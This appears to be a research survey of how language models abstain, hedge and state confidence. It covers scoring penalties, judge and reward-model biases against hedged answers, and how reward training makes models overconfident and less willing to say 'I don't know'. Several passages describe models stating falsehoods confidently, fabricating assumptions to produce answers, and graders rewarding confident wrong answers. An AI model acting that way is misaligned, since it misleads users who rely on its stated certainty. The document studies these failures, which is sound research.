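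Adding "Unknown" to multiple-choice tests with four options lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points on average. Many of the questions were easy for these models, but GPT-5.4-nano got only 50.6% right on LogiQA, a set of reasoning questions from Chinese civil service exams. After correction for guessing, its estimated knowledge there was about 34%, not far above the 24% on FLD. Yet with the same wording, it chose "Unknown" on 69.4% of the FLD problems and only 5.6% of the LogiQA questions, and it answered 44% of the LogiQA questions wrongly.

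Models often leave such an option unused in other tests too. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) gave 13 models conflicting information and asked a question that the information didn't settle. Even when "Can't be answered" was one of the options, most models picked one of the conflicting answers in most cases. Eleven of the 13 had the same order of preference among kinds of source as when they couldn't abstain.

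Whether Ling and colleagues' "Unknown" option did harm depends on how heavily errors are penalized. For every 100 logic problems, the models gave about 79 right and 21 wrong answers without the option, and about 59 right and 6 wrong answers with it. If each right answer earns one point and each error loses one, they score about 59 without the option and 54 with it. If each error loses three points, they score about 17 without it and 42 with it. The prompt didn't state a penalty, so the models had no information about whether the user would prefer more right answers or fewer errors.

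### Telling models what an error costs

An obvious remedy is to tell the model the penalty for a wrong answer. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) tested this in *Honesty over Accuracy* on 11 models from six developers, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. They told the models that they could answer "I don't know", and that a right answer earned one point, an abstention earned nothing and an error lost 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, depending on the prompt. The models were supposed to maximise their expected score, which meant answering only when their confidence exceeded 50%, 83%, 96% or 99%, respectively. A control prompt offered "I don't know" without mentioning points.

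The penalties had almost no effect on two of the three tests. On GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems, abstention stayed close to zero. On MedQA, which has 1,273 medical exam questions, none of the 11 models abstained under any of the five prompts, although "I don't know" was option E. Their error rates on MedQA ranged from 6% to 36%. At a penalty of 25, even a model with 6% errors would score −56 points per 100 questions, while one that always abstained would score zero.

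These models may have ignored the penalty or overestimated their chances of being right, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between the two. A model that puts its chance at 99.5% on every question should answer at all four penalties, however wrong that estimate is. Moon's test gave small models the probability, so they didn't have to estimate it, and they still made little use of the threshold.

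In one reply to a GSM8K problem, DeepSeek-V3 appeared to act against its own doubts. The problem asks for the combined salary of two people, Adrien and Lylah, after a rise, but doesn't say clearly whether both got the same increase. DeepSeek-V3 noted the ambiguity and the five-point penalty, and wrote that the safest reply was "I don't know". Although nothing forced it to choose, it then continued "But if forced to choose..." and answered 99,076.92, which the grader marked as wrong.

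However, the calculation is sound if both salaries rose by 40%. Adrien earned $40,000, 30% more than Lylah, so Lylah earned 40,000/1.3, or about $30,769. Raising the total by 40% gives $99,077. The example supports the claim that stated doubt doesn't always lead to abstention, but it is poor evidence that the model should have foreseen an error. Low abstention on an easy test is partly excusable if ambiguous questions or faulty answer keys account for some of the remaining errors.

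The penalties did matter on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that the models answered correctly between 24% and 74% of the time. GPT-4o abstained on 4.91% of the questions with no penalty and on 20.76% when an error lost 100 points. DeepSeek-Chat's abstention rate rose from 1.56% to 10.94%. Both models still abstained far too rarely, since a 99% confidence threshold would rule out most answers to questions this hard.

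Mohamadi and colleagues go too far in concluding that prompts can't override training that rewards any answer over none. Even the GPQA results don't support so strong a claim, and later models respond better to prompts. All four of the larger models Kalai and colleagues tested earned a higher net score when the prompt announced a scoring rule equivalent to a one-point penalty than when the same penalty was applied unannounced. Grok 4's score rose from 2 to 22 points per 100 questions, and GPT-5's from 5 to 18. At higher penalties, the models still answered too often.

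### When is "don't know" doubt, and when is it evasion?

The most useful check is to record which questions a model declines to answer and then make it answer them, as interviewers did with people in the 1998 pilot for the American National Election Studies. If the forced answers are much worse than the ones the model gave freely, the abstentions reflected doubt. Whether the model should have answered anyway depends on the penalty for an error. Suppose a right answer earns one point, an abstention earns none, and a share *p* of the forced answers are right. Abstaining then scores better on average when an error loses more than *p*/(1 − *p*) points.

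| Model and test | Right when the model could abstain but answered | Right when it had to answer questions it had abstained on | Penalty above which abstaining was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, SimpleQA | 43% | about 9% | 0.1 points |
| GPT-5.4-nano, FLD | 76% | 52.5% | 1.1 points |
| Three small models, FLD and FOLIO | 91% | 66% | 1.9 points |

The 9% is the net estimate from two full runs, while the other figures in that column come from asking the abstained problems again. The abstentions were informative in all three rows. GPT-5-mini's abstentions were useful for almost any purpose in which errors matter. For the logic problems, a student practising for a test without penalties would do better with the guesses, while someone checking a contract might prefer "Unknown" to an answer with a one-in-three chance of being wrong. The clearest evasion is the case with an 83.4% success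 rate, where an error would have to lose about five points to justify abstaining.

Opinion questions need a different check because they have no right answer. Mahajan and colleagues' results suggest testing whether a model's forced choices on questions it answers neutrally when allowed help predict its choices elsewhere. If they don't, the neutral option removed mostly noise. If a model answers "Depends" to everything, the option has hidden any preferences the model has.

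The option's wording can be ambiguous. "Unknown", for example, can mean that the facts don't settle the question or that the model can't work out the answer. Offering these as separate options would distinguish the two. Wachter and colleagues note that middle options such as "maybe" are similarly ambiguous, because survey respondents choose them for several reasons, and that choosing one is not the same as declining to answer.

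Asking a question twice can also reveal doubt that offering "I don't know" once would miss. *Second Guess* (2026) asks a small model a question with four options, then asks it again with "I don't know" as a fifth. Any change of answer counts as an abstention, even a switch between two of the original options. This method would catch some unstable guesses from a model that never picks "I don't know", but it would miss wrong answers that stay the same.

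## Do judges and reward models mark down hedged answers?

A model that has to answer can still hedge, for example by replying "probably 1931". A grader that checks only the year ignores the hedge, but reward models and judge models evaluate the whole reply, so "probably" can change the score.

### When hedging pays

Suppose that a hedge lowers the score of a right answer by *h* points and raises the score of a wrong answer by *g* points. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, hedging it changes the expected score by

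(1 − p)g − ph.

When *g* and *h* are both positive, this is above zero if

p < g/(g + h).

If a grader deducts *h* = 0.2 points for hedging a right answer and adds *g* = 0.3 points for hedging a wrong one, it encourages hedging only when the model's chance of being right is below the cut-off of 0.3/0.5, or 60%. A model with a 40% chance of being right about 1931 gains 0.6 × 0.3 − 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.10 points on average by adding "probably". With a 90% chance of being right, it loses 0.15 points on average.

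If the grader also takes 0.1 points off a wrong answer for hedging (*g* = −0.1), hedging lowers the expected score by 0.14 points when the answer has a 40% chance of being right, and by 0.19 points when it has a 90% chance. Even an answer that is certain to be wrong loses 0.1 points if it is hedged. When a grader marks down hedges on both right and wrong answers, a model scores best by never hedging, however unsure it is.

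Unlike binary grading, a grader with a negative *g* therefore gives a model a reason to sound sure. The important measurement is how hedging changes the score of a wrong answer, because a sensible scoring rule can deduct points for hedging a right one.

### A reward model and the people behind it

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) tested a reward model that the open-source project OpenAssistant had trained on human preferences. They used it to score questions such as "What is the capital of Palau?" paired with the opening words of a reply. Plain openings averaged 4.03 points, emphatic ones such as "I'm certain it's" averaged 0.82, and hedged ones averaged −1.86.

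These scores depend on more than how sure the reply sounds. Zhou and colleagues also showed the openings to 25 people, who chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up later. They chose to rely on it 89% of the time after an emphatic opening, 86% after a plain one and 9.5% after a hedge. Readers therefore treated plain statements as confident, but the reward model scored plain openings 3.2 points above emphatic ones.

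The human preferences used to train the reward model show a similar but much weaker pattern. Zhou and colleagues examined four datasets of paired texts, one chosen and one rejected. Hedges appeared in 4.47% of the chosen texts and 5.02% of the rejected ones. In direct comparisons, raters picked hedged texts 9% less often than plain texts and 8% less often than emphatic ones. They also slightly preferred plain texts to emphatic ones. Zhou and colleagues concluded that raters are biased against uncertainty but not in favour of emphasis.

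However, the datasets don't hold the content of the texts constant. A rater may reject a text that begins "I'm not sure" because the rest of it is vague or wrong. The small difference in the datasets could therefore overstate how much people dislike the hedge itself.

The reward model's scores have a different weakness because they are for fragments such as "I think it's", with no answer after them. These scores may be a poor guide to how the model scores complete sentences. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 points implies that raters would prefer the plain version 99.7% of the time, a far more lopsided preference than those in the datasets.

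### Judges with an answer key

Judge models work from instructions, so a developer can tell them to mark only whether an answer is right. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests whether judges do this. In one part, the judge is given a question, a reference answer and a chatbot's reply, and labels the reply correct or incorrect. The researchers used GPT-4o to add common hedges or emphatic phrases to the replies, and people then checked and refined the wording.

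The added phrases don't change whether the answer is right, so an ideal judge would give every version the same verdict, and *g* and *h* would both be zero. The table shows how often five judges accepted GPT-4's replies, 844 of which were right and 156 wrong.

| Judge | Right replies accepted, plain → hedged | Wrong replies accepted, plain → hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% → 47.8% | 53.2% → 12.8% |
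| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% → 91.8% | 32.1% → 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% → 77.4% | 14.7% → 10.2% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% → 88.5% | 8.3% → 11.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% → 73.7% | 17.9% → 11.4% |

With four of the five judges, hedging made both right and wrong replies less likely to pass, so a model would score best with these judges by never hedging. For example, if GPT-4o is the judge and a reply has a 60% chance of being right, hedging lowers its chance of passing by 0.6 × 19.0 + 0.4 × 6.5, or 14 percentage points.

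The researchers report the right-hand column as a rise in the judges' accuracy, because the judges rejected more of the wrong replies. But they rejected the additional replies for hedging, which is a bad reason. A hedge did not indicate whether a reply matched the reference answer, and the judges could check that directly because they were shown the reference answer.

GPT-4 Turbo was the exception, accepting slightly more right and wrong replies when they were hedged. Its change on wrong replies was only about five of the 156, so it could be chance. The penalties also varied with the set of replies being judged. When GPT-4o judged right replies from another chatbot, hedging reduced acceptance by only 6.6 percentage points, from 88.9% to 82.3%.

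Some of the effect may come from judges mistaking hedges for abstentions. EMBER's phrases come from Zhou and colleagues' list of the ones that models use most, and one of its replies begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" before naming a character in a television series. SimpleQA's instructions tell its judge to treat such a reply as an answer. A judge without that rule might mark it as an abstention because of its opening words. The reply would lose the point whether the judge misunderstood it or was biased against hedging, but clearer instructions could fix a misunderstanding more easily than a bias. The EMBER researchers tried several ways of prompting the judges, some of which reduced the problem, but none removed it.

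### What hedging does to a comparison

Judges often compare two replies instead of checking one against an answer key. The second part of EMBER has 823 comparisons between a right reply and a wrong one. When both replies were plain, GPT-4o chose the right one 93.3% of the time. When only the right reply contained a hedge, this fell to 88.3%. Llama 3 70B fell from 88.5% to 72.0%, and Llama 3 8B fell from 77.0% to 46.8%, slightly below chance.

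Adding an emphatic phrase to only the correct reply also lowered GPT-4o's accuracy, to 90.9%. Hedging both replies left accuracy almost unchanged at 93.1%. A model therefore loses little in these comparisons if it hedges as often as its rivals, but it is at a disadvantage if it hedges more.

The researchers then had Llama 3 70B compare replies from GPT-4o with replies from the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo. GPT-4o won 58.6% of the comparisons when neither model hedged. When the researchers added hedges only to GPT-4o's replies, without changing their content, its win rate fell to 22.8%.

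This drop of 35.8 points is more than twice the same judge's drop on pairs with one right and one wrong reply. In the new comparisons, both replies could be right or both wrong, so the judge may have had less besides the wording to base its choice on. The comparison is also extreme because one model had hedges and the other had none. The effect should be much smaller between two real models that hedge at slightly different rates.

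Hedging barely changed human judges' accuracy. Nine people marked plain, emphatic and hedged versions of 100 replies against reference answers, with three people per version. They were 87.3% accurate on the plain and emphatic versions and 87.0% on the hedged ones. A test this size could miss a bias of a few points, but it would probably have detected a drop as large as GPT-4o's 19 points.

A difference in tasks may explain why that result seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' evidence of a human bias. The EMBER judges had an answer key and decided whether a reply matched it, whereas the raters in the preference datasets chose which of two texts was better. A person can dislike a hedge and still mark the answer as correct. Asking raters to judge correctness separately from preference might therefore keep some of the bias out of the data.

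All five EMBER judges are models from 2024 or earlier, and larger models were generally less sensitive to the added phrases. The five judges' scores are therefore weak evidence of how much a current judge would deduct for hedging.

### Five reward models in 2026

*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on questions from four datasets, covering school mathematics, academic subjects, general knowledge and a mixture of reasoning tasks. One of them, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, led RewardBench 2, a standard ranking of reward models. The test compared "The answer is X" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X".

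Fein and colleagues argue that a reward model that can do the task should order the replies as follows:

plain right ≥ hedged right ≥ hedged wrong ≥ plain wrong.

This is the same as requiring that *h* and *g* are not negative. To test it, they measured how often a hedged wrong answer scored above the same wrong answer stated plainly, and how often a hedged right answer scored above a plain wrong one. A reward model that always followed the order would get 100% on both measures, and one that chose at random would get 50%.

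They then applied a correction and repeated the test. Each figure in the table is an equally weighted average over the four datasets.

| Reward model | Hedged wrong above plain wrong, before → after correction | Hedged right above plain wrong, before → after correction |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 34% → 46% | 40% → 49% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 5% → 60% | 28% → 60% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 13% → 64% | 53% → 74% |
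| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 26% → 70% | 52% → 75% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 5% → 60% | 46% → 72% |

Before the correction, all five reward models usually gave a wrong answer a lower score if it expressed doubt. Skywork-Llama-8B, which led the ranking, scored the hedged version of a wrong mathematics answer above the unhedged version only 0.7% of the time. The only exception among the 20 combinations of model and dataset was AllenAI-Llama-8B on the general knowledge questions, where the hedged wrong answer scored higher 62.6% of the time.

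The right-hand column compares hedged right answers with plain wrong ones. Three of the five models scored the wrong answer higher more often than not. Adding the hedge to the right answer cut the models' accuracy by an average of 22.6 percentage points. Skywork-Llama-8B's accuracy fell from about 73% to 46%.

The DeBERTa model that Zhou and colleagues tested had the smallest penalty, at 9.4 points. But it chose the right answer only about half the time when neither answer had a hedge, so it had little accuracy to lose. Its results also suggest that the fragments in the earlier test made the bias look larger than it is. Its scores for fragments implied that it would prefer the plain version of a right answer 99.7% of the time, but with complete answers it did so between 49% and 79% of the time, depending on the questions.

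### Could the reward models have good reason to deduct?

A reward model has no answer key, so it can score a wrong answer as correct. If it gives that answer a high probability of being correct, it should deduct points for hedging. A reward model can therefore apply a sensible penalty for needless hedges and still somewhat favor unhedged wrong answers over hedged ones.

Fein and colleagues separated the questions on which a reward model ranked the right answer first, when no answers were hedged, from those on which it didn't. If the deduction for hedging depended on whether the model could identify the right answer, it should have been much less common in the second group.

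Skywork-Llama-8B marked down hedging nearly every time, whether or not it had ranked the right answer first. Averaged over the datasets, it scored the plain version of the right answer higher than the hedged one 98% of the time when it had ranked that answer first, and 94% of the time when it hadn't.

The correction works by editing the numbers inside the reward model. For each reply, the model computes a long list of numbers, called a vector, and turns it into a score. Fein and colleagues took pairs of replies that differed only in the hedge, averaged the vectors for each kind, and subtracted the plain average from the hedged one. After rescaling to length 1, the result is a direction **p** that represents hedging. They then removed that direction from each new vector **v**:

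**v**′ = **v** − (**p** · **v**)**p**.

The product **p** · **v** measures how far **v** extends in the hedging direction. For example, if **v** is (3, 4) and **p** is (1, 0), the product is 3 and the corrected vector is (0, 4). The reward model computes its score from the corrected vector, so developers don't have to retrain it.

After the correction, Skywork-Llama-8B's choice between plain and hedged answers depended much more on whether it could identify the right answer. It chose the plain version of the right answer 65% of the time when it had ranked that answer first and 39% of the time when it hadn't, a gap of 26 points, up from 4 before the correction. Its average accuracy on RewardBench 2 stayed at 70.1%.

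However, the correction also removed some deductions that Fein and colleagues' own ordering requires. On mathematics questions that Skywork-Llama-8B had ranked correctly, it always scored the plain right answer above the needlessly hedged one before the correction, but did so only 60% of the time afterwards. Most of the corrected figures for wrong answers are also closer to 50% than to 100%, so the correction brought the models closer to ranking answers without regard to hedges than to ranking them in the ideal order.

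Confidence labels produced a weaker bias in some models. Fein and colleagues labelled right answers with "low", "medium" or "high" confidence and checked whether the reward models preferred higher labels on questions they had ranked correctly. For Skywork-Llama-8B, the correlation was 0.35. Completely removing the confidence directions reduced it to 0.13, apparently because they contained useful information as well as bias. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the same change raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39.

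These percentages don't measure the size of the deduction. A reward model would score 0% on the first test in the table whether it took 0.01 points or ten points off every hedged wrong answer. The size matters when developers train a language model on the scores, which the next section covers.

The comparison of plain and hedged replies also used only one hedge, and a fairly strong one. In Zhou and colleagues' test, readers relied on the answer 8% of the time after "I'm not entirely sure, maybe it's", 44% after "I think it's" and 77% after "It's highly likely it's". A grader that heavily penalises the first phrase may score the last one more like a plain statement.

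### The case for deducting something

A needless hedge makes a right answer less useful, because readers may spend time checking it or ignore it. We can measure this loss of usefulness using Zhou and colleagues' experiments. In their trivia game, players earned a point for relying on a right answer, lost one for relying on a wrong answer, and scored zero for choosing to look it up.

Suppose players rely on 86.3% of plain answers and 9.5% of hedged ones, as people did in the test without scores. Hedging a right answer then lowers a player's score by 0.863 − 0.095 = 0.768 points on average, and hedging a wrong answer raises it by the same amount. Since *g* and *h* are equal, a hedge helps the player only if the answer has less than a 50% chance of being right. If the chance is 95%, hedging lowers the score by 0.69 points on average.

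If a reader lost three points instead of one for relying on a wrong answer, *g* would be three times as large as *h* and the cut-off would rise to 75%. This matches the confidence threshold for abstaining under that penalty, because a reader who sees a strong hedge mostly behaves as if there were no answer. A grader acting in this reader's interest would deduct a good deal for hedging right answers but also add points for hedging wrong ones.

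Needless hedges hurt players' decisions in the game. Groups of 25 people played 50 rounds each, and Zhou and colleagues left out the worst-performing fifth to exclude careless players. When five of the first 20 replies hedged a right answer, players made the right decision 66% of the time in those rounds. The figure was 76% when five replies confidently gave a wrong answer instead.

Needless hedges did more immediate harm than confident errors, but players recovered from them more fully. In the later rounds, where the wording matched the accuracy, players who had seen needless hedges made the right decision 98% of the time, compared with 86% for players who had seen confident errors. A grader that looks at one reply at a time would miss the lasting harm from confident errors.

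Excessive doubt can also turn sound reasoning into a bad answer. FutureSearch, which tests AI forecasting, describes a Claude Opus 4.6 agent that had to estimate the chance that more than 1.3 million people would vote in New York's 2025 mayoral election. The agent multiplied the 1.1 million votes in the primary by 1.22, the historical ratio, and got 1.34 million. It then called the ratio "unstable across cycles" and put the chance of passing 1.3 million at only 25%, but more than 2 million people voted.

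The agent was right to doubt the ratio, since the true figure was above 1.8. But the ratio could have been too low as well as too high, so this doubt was a reason to move the forecast towards 50%, not past it to 25%. If the agent had forecast 60%, its Brier score on this question would have been 0.16 instead of 0.56. A grader that rewarded all expressions of doubt would encourage this kind of mistake.

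### Written rules for scoring hedges

Some scoring rules state how a grader should treat hedges. SimpleQA's instructions set *g* and *h* to zero. Under Microsoft AI's training rules for factual questions, both are positive, so hedging raises the expected score when an answer is doubtful enough.

OpenAI has published a similar order of preference for its models' replies. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. The document's first version, from May 2024, ranks outcomes from best to worst as follows:

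1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer.

OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an August 2026 update to the document. The summary lists a clarification about false premises and a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits, but no change to this ranking.

If "no answer" is left out, OpenAI's ranking matches Fein and colleagues' ideal order. The reward models they tested usually scored a plain wrong answer above a hedged wrong one, reversing the last two places, and three of the five usually scored it above a hedged right one too. Four of the five EMBER judges also favoured plain wrong answers over hedged ones. Neither study tested OpenAI's own reward models, so the results don't show whether its training follows the ranking. OpenAI acknowledges that its released models do not yet fully reflect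 the document.

A user's instructions may also override the ranking. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, thezvi's commentary on the February 2025 version, lists "Express uncertainty" among the guidelines. These are the lowest level of instruction in the spec, and context alone can override them. A model could therefore reasonably treat "answer with a name only" as permission to leave out a hedge it would otherwise include.

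When a model should hedge depends on how far apart the outcomes' scores are, not just on their order. Suppose a grader gives 1 point for a plain right answer, 0.8 for a hedged right answer, 0 for abstaining, −0.5 for a hedged wrong answer and −1 for a plain wrong answer. A model then does best by abstaining when its chance of being right is below 38%, hedging between 38% and 71%, and answering plainly above that.

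A grader can follow OpenAI's ranking exactly and still give a model no reason to hedge. If the scores are instead 1, 0.2, 0, −0.9 and −1, the order is the same, but hedging scores better on average than a plain answer only when the chance of being right is below 11%, and better than abstaining only when it is above 82%. Both can't hold at once, so the model does best by answering plainly above 50% and abstaining below it.

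## Does training on these rewards make models overconfident?

A reward model's penalty for hedging affects users only if training on its scores changes what the language model writes. Researchers test this by comparing models before and after training. The natural starting point is the pretrained model, whose answers no grader has scored yet.

### Pretrained models can be well calibrated

Pretraining tends to make a model calibrated, because probabilities that match real frequencies also predict text better. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, imagine a model that gives its favourite answer a probability of 70% on questions where that answer is right only 60% of the time. The pretraining loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what the text really said. If the other 30% is all on one alternative, which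 is right the rest of the time, the loss is

−0.6 ln 0.7 − 0.4 ln 0.3 ≈ 0.696.

Lowering the model's confidence from 70% to 60% reduces the loss to 0.673, the lowest possible value for these questions. Training should therefore remove the overconfidence, provided the model can easily learn which questions are affected.

Nakkiran and colleagues tested this on models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters. They had each model answer the same question many times, grouped answers with the same meaning, and took the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence. Pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered with a word or a sentence, but post-trained versions were not reliably calibrated.

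Pretrained models that reasoned step by step before answering were also poorly calibrated, so a model can be poorly calibrated without having been trained on rewards. According to Nakkiran and colleagues, a model can correct its overconfidence only if it can predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to give each answer. That is hard when the answer depends on a long calculation.

The best-known example of the change comes from the calibration plots OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023. Researchers still cite them as evidence that pretrained models are calibrated and that RLHF makes them overconfident. The plots are now mainly of historical interest, and comparing one model before and after post-training can't identify which part of post-training caused the change.

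### Why a calibrated model still states falsehoods

A model that has never seen a person's birthday could give all 365 dates the same probability. It would be perfectly calibrated, but almost any date it wrote would be wrong. Kalai and colleagues' bound on such errors, the source of the earlier 20% figure for birthdays, builds on an idea of Alan Turing's. If 20% of the items in a random sample appear in it exactly once, there is about a 20% chance that the next item drawn won't be in the sample. Likewise, if 20% of the birthday statements in the training data are the only mention of that birthday, about 20% of the birthdays the model is asked for next won't be in that data, and the model can't work them out from a pattern in the other birthdays.

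The full bound applies to a simplified setting in which each question has one right answer, picked at random, and abstaining also counts as valid. With a probability of at least 99%,

error rate ≥ s − 2/E − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here N is the number of training examples, s is the share of them that contain a fact seen exactly once, and E is the smallest number of wrong answers to any question, which is 364 for birthdays. If s is 20% and N is 100 million, the two middle terms subtract about 0.5 and 1.5 percentage points, so a perfectly calibrated model must get at least 18% wrong. With a million examples, the bound is only about 8%.

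The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It compares how often the model produces replies it considers likely (those with a probability above 1/E) with how often those replies occur in its training text. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors. But if only 5% of the replies in the training text are abstentions, its δ would be 0.95, and the bound would no longer require any errors. The bound therefore applies to models that state dates about as often as people do, and not to models that developers have later trained to abstain.

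Some fabrication therefore starts before any grader is involved, even if the training data contains no errors. The bound also explains why models rarely get national capitals wrong, since texts mention those many times. It doesn't explain as well why models invent book and article references, because Kalai and colleagues expect real references to appear repeatedly in the data. They suggest that models invent them because a neural network stores information less reliably than a database.

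Kalai and colleagues also point out that a model that no longer makes things up should be poorly calibrated as measured by δ. Worse calibration after post-training can therefore suggest that the model has learned to abstain, so researchers also need to check whether its confidence exceeds its accuracy.

### How a correctness reward turns 60% into 100%

A reward for right answers can remove calibration without any penalty for hedging. Suppose a model often meets questions for which two years are plausible, and all it can tell is that the earlier year is right 60% of the time. If it gives the earlier year with probability x, its expected reward is

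0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) = 0.4 + 0.2x.

This is highest when x is 1. The table compares the expected reward with the pretraining loss, for which lower is better.

| Probability on the likelier year | Expected reward | Pretraining loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.693 |
| 60% | 0.52 | 0.673 |
| 90% | 0.58 | 0.984 |
| 99% | 0.598 | 1.848 |
| 100% | 0.60 | infinite |

Pretraining trains the model to give the more likely year 60% of the time, while the correctness reward trains it to give that year 100% of the time. Someone who asks the question once benefits, because the chance of a right answer rises from 52% to 60%. But someone who asks ten times to see whether the answers agree will get the same year every time, even though it is wrong in 40% of such cases. The expected calibration error (ECE) rises from 0 to 0.40.

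This reward checks only the year, so it does not favor confident wording. The derivation predicts that computed probabilities and repeated samples will stop being useful measures of the model's doubt, but it does not predict that the model will claim to be certain.

In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) give a more general version but overstate it. Their proposition is that any model that maximises the reward puts all its probability on a single written solution, but a model can earn just as much by dividing the probability among several solutions that reach the right answer. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) claims only that such training can concentrate much of the probability on single outputs.

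Developers can also limit the effect with an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for spreading its probability over more answers. If the bonus has a weight of 0.1 in the example, the best value of x falls from 100% to 1/(1 + e^−2), or 88%, which is still far above 60%.

### Stated confidence before and after RLHF

*Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compared two open models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, before and after training on human preferences. The models answered multiple-choice questions that require common sense and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Their ratings varied before this training but were mostly near 10 after it.

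Leng and colleagues suspected that the reward model was making language models overconfident. They took pairs of replies from a standard test, one that people had chosen and one they had rejected, and added a random confidence rating to each. When two copies of the same reply differed only in the rating, reward models consistently gave a higher score to the copy with the higher rating, even if people had rejected the reply. This fits the bias against hedges that Fein and colleagues found.

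Leng and colleagues also trained models, and those results are less clear. They conclude that ordinary RLHF made calibration worse, but for Llama 3 8B, their figures show a lower ECE after RLHF in 9 of 12 comparisons. On the common-sense questions, for example, accuracy rose from 71.8% to 76.4% and the ECE fell from 0.208 to 0.173. If the model was overconfident at every confidence level, its average stated confidence rose from about 92.6% to 93.7%, a smaller increase than in its accuracy. The ECE of the other model, Mistral 7B, rose on five of six tests when it answered without reasoning first, though never by more than 0.02.

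Both models were also badly overconfident before RLHF began. When Llama 3 8B had to answer school mathematics problems without working them out, it got 12% right and had an ECE of 0.86, which implies an average stated confidence of about 98%. That confidence must have come from pretraining text or the examples used in instruction tuning, rather than from RLHF.

Two further training runs provide better evidence of a causal effect. The prompts in the ordinary run never asked for a confidence rating, so the reward model had none to score. In the second run, Leng and colleagues added a request for a rating to a quarter of the single-turn prompts. In the third, they used the same prompts as in the second but first retrained the reward model to prefer low ratings on worse replies.

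A reward model that gives higher scores to high confidence ratings can make a language model claim more certainty, but mainly when training includes such ratings. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, Llama 3 8B's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.46 before RLHF and 0.43 after ordinary RLHF. When training included confidence ratings, ECE was 0.55 with the usual reward model and 0.40 with the retrained one. If all the calibration error came from overconfidence, the average stated confidence in these two runs was about 99% and 87%. The two runs differed only in the reward model, and the retrained one produced a lower ECE on all six tests when the language model answered directly.

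### Confidence after training on checkable answers

Ma and colleagues measured the effect of RLVR, where the reward depends on whether the final answer passes a check. They trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems using Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm that compares the rewards of several answers to the same question. The model's average confidence rose steadily during training, from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its confidence varied less from answer to answer.

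They also measured the part of the calibration error that comes from answers whose confidence exceeds their accuracy. On AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, this overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362. The rise is modest and comes from one model on 30 problems, although it attempted each problem eight times.

In *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, by contrast, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026) report that calibration improved after training. They trained the same model with the same algorithm on the same collection of problems, then had it state its confidence on seven mathematics tests. Its accuracy rose from 43.9% to 70.6%, and its ECE fell from 0.472 to 0.199. After training on programming problems, its ECE on programming tests fell from 0.418 to 0.182. These figures are averages over several training runs.

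Average confidence can't exceed accuracy by more than the ECE. After training, Fan and colleagues' model therefore had an average confidence of at most 91% on the mathematics tests and 76% on programming. Both figures seem too low for a model that is almost always 98% sure. But Fan and colleagues describe models trained this way as "systematically overconfident", and an ECE of 0.199 is large.

The choice of tests may explain much of the disagreement. Ma and colleagues used one hard competition, while Fan and colleagues' average includes easier problems on which the model improved a lot. If stated confidence stays high regardless of accuracy, the gap between the two will shrink where accuracy rises and remain wide where problems are still too hard. ECE would then fall because the answers improved, even if the model had become no better at judging them.

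The training algorithm can affect a model's calibration as much as the reward does. *Uncalibrated Reasoning* (2025) describes models trained to predict the probability of uncertain yes-or-no outcomes, using a log-likelihood reward that is highest on average when the stated probability is accurate. Models trained with GRPO became highly overconfident, while those trained with two other algorithms, PPO and RLOO, were well calibrated. The paper attributes the difference to GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards for each question. Ma and colleagues also used GRPO, so the correctness reward may not have caused all of the overconfidence they measured.

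### Models that stop saying "I don't know"

The effect on abstention is larger and more consistent. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Song, Shi and Zhao (2025) trained four models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on about 40,000 competition problems. Each problem came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, but all the problems had answers, so that reply was never rewarded.

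Song and colleagues then tested the models on word problems that can't be solved. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of these before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models declined 1% or fewer after training.

Song and colleagues asked one trained model to find the number erased from a list of consecutive numbers, given the average of the rest. They had deleted the information that the list started at 1. The model assumed that the list had 18 numbers and answered 37, which is correct for a list from 27 to 44. However, a list from 1 to 69 with 7 erased has the same average. Nothing in the problem favoured 18 numbers, but assuming that length let the model give an answer.

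In a second set of runs, Song and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, for which only "I don't know" earned a point. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then declined 85% of the unsolvable word problems. It also declined 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, compared with 9% when trained without the unanswerable problems, even though the training problems were all mathematical. Its accuracy on solvable problems fell by 0 to 7 percentage points, depending on the test. The smallest model barely changed, still declining only 4% of the word problems.

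The two sets of runs used different problems and rewarded different responses, so the experiment can't separate the effect of seeing unanswerable problems from the effect of being rewarded for declining them. But it does show that training a model to reason doesn't have to make it abstain less.

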